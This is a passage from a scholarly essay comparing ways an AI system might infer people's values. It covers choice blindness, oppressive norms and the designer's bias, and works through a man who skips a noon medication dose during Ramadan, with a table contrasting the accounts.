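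An observer has to follow someone over time and ask what he is aiming at to recognise an aspiration. She also needs a way to tell growth from manipulation, since a cult recruit may describe his progress in the same words as the student. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that informed preferences can't settle such cases, because the person may be no better informed after the change than before.

### Invented reasons and unjust norms

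Every method that asks people for their reasons assumes that they can report them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements. The researchers then used a trick survey form to reverse the meaning of two statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said.

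Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reply to this kind of evidence is that a reason can justify an action even if it didn't cause it, and an AI system that acts for people needs to know what would justify its conduct. This is a good answer to the question of how a system ought to behave, but it doesn't help predict behaviour. People who will defend either side of a moral question are also uncertain guides to what they would stand by. Asking them again a week later, or checking their stated reasons against new choices, would help show which reasons last.

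Another objection is that an assistant could learn oppressive norms. Many communities, for example, have had a norm that a wife should obey her husband. An assistant that learned the standards of a "good wife" from such a community might help a husband keep his wife from taking a job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive, so they require standards that nobody could reasonably reject. They also suggest giving more say to those a system could harm most.

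The wife has good grounds to reject the norm, so the test gives the right result. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and if she has adapted to her position, she may not object. Evidence about need is more useful in that case, because isolation or depression can harm her whether or not she accepts the norm.

Critics can also object that thick models bring in their designers' views of what matters. Edelman and colleagues answer that preference methods do this too. The possible comparisons are endless, so anyone who wants to learn whether a woman values integrity has to know which few questions would reveal it. They think stating the theory openly is more honest. This fairly answers economists who claim to be neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular theory is right. A designer could at least run the same data through two rival lists of values and report which conclusions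 change.

### One man's fast

The accounts would interpret Yusuf's fast differently, and each would require other evidence about him.

| Account | What an observer needs to observe | What she has to assume | What she would conclude about the fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | His health when he fasts and when he doesn't | How much harm is serious | It leaves no need unmet until it begins to harm him |
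| Reasons | His choices, and the concepts he applies to them | He makes sensible use of limited thought | In Ramadan, devotion counts for more with him than hunger |
| Social role | His community's rules and who is exempt | The rules are ones he could not reasonably reject | He is keeping a rule that applies to healthy adults |
| Values from conversation | What he says he attends to | He can report it accurately | Fasting is part of living well for him |
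| Values from other values | His beliefs, and some of his other values | He works out means from ends | He fasts because he wants to obey God |
| Weighted values | Choices in which devotion conflicts with other values | Everyone means the same by "devotion" | He gives devotion a large weight |
| Flourishing | How his life is going in several areas | Which areas count, and how to combine them | It is good for him unless his health suffers too much |
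| Aspiration | How he changes over the years | The change is one he can endorse | He is trying to become more patient |

A man who fasts only because his family is watching would behave the same way at the table as a man who fasts out of commitment. An observer could learn something from what each man does alone, though the first might keep fasting from habit.

Suppose Yusuf has Marta's illness and takes a tablet at dawn, at noon and in the evening. During Ramadan he skips the noon tablet because swallowing it would break his fast. An IRL algorithm that doesn't account for Ramadan might infer that he values the medicine less than before. His doctor, who knows that missed doses damage the kidneys, would say he needs the noon tablet just as much as before.

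Islamic law exempts people whom fasting would seriously harm. If Yusuf fasts to obey God, the analyst can predict that he will take the tablet once he believes both the doctor's warning and the exemption. She could not have predicted this from the weight he gives to devotion, which may not have changed, or from his need for the medicine, which he has had all along.

Yusuf might understand all this and still keep the fast. The doctor can then be right that he will come to harm, and Yusuf can be right that fasting matters more to him. If they discuss why he skips the dose, the doctor may be able to prescribe a longer-acting tablet that Yusuf can take before dawn.
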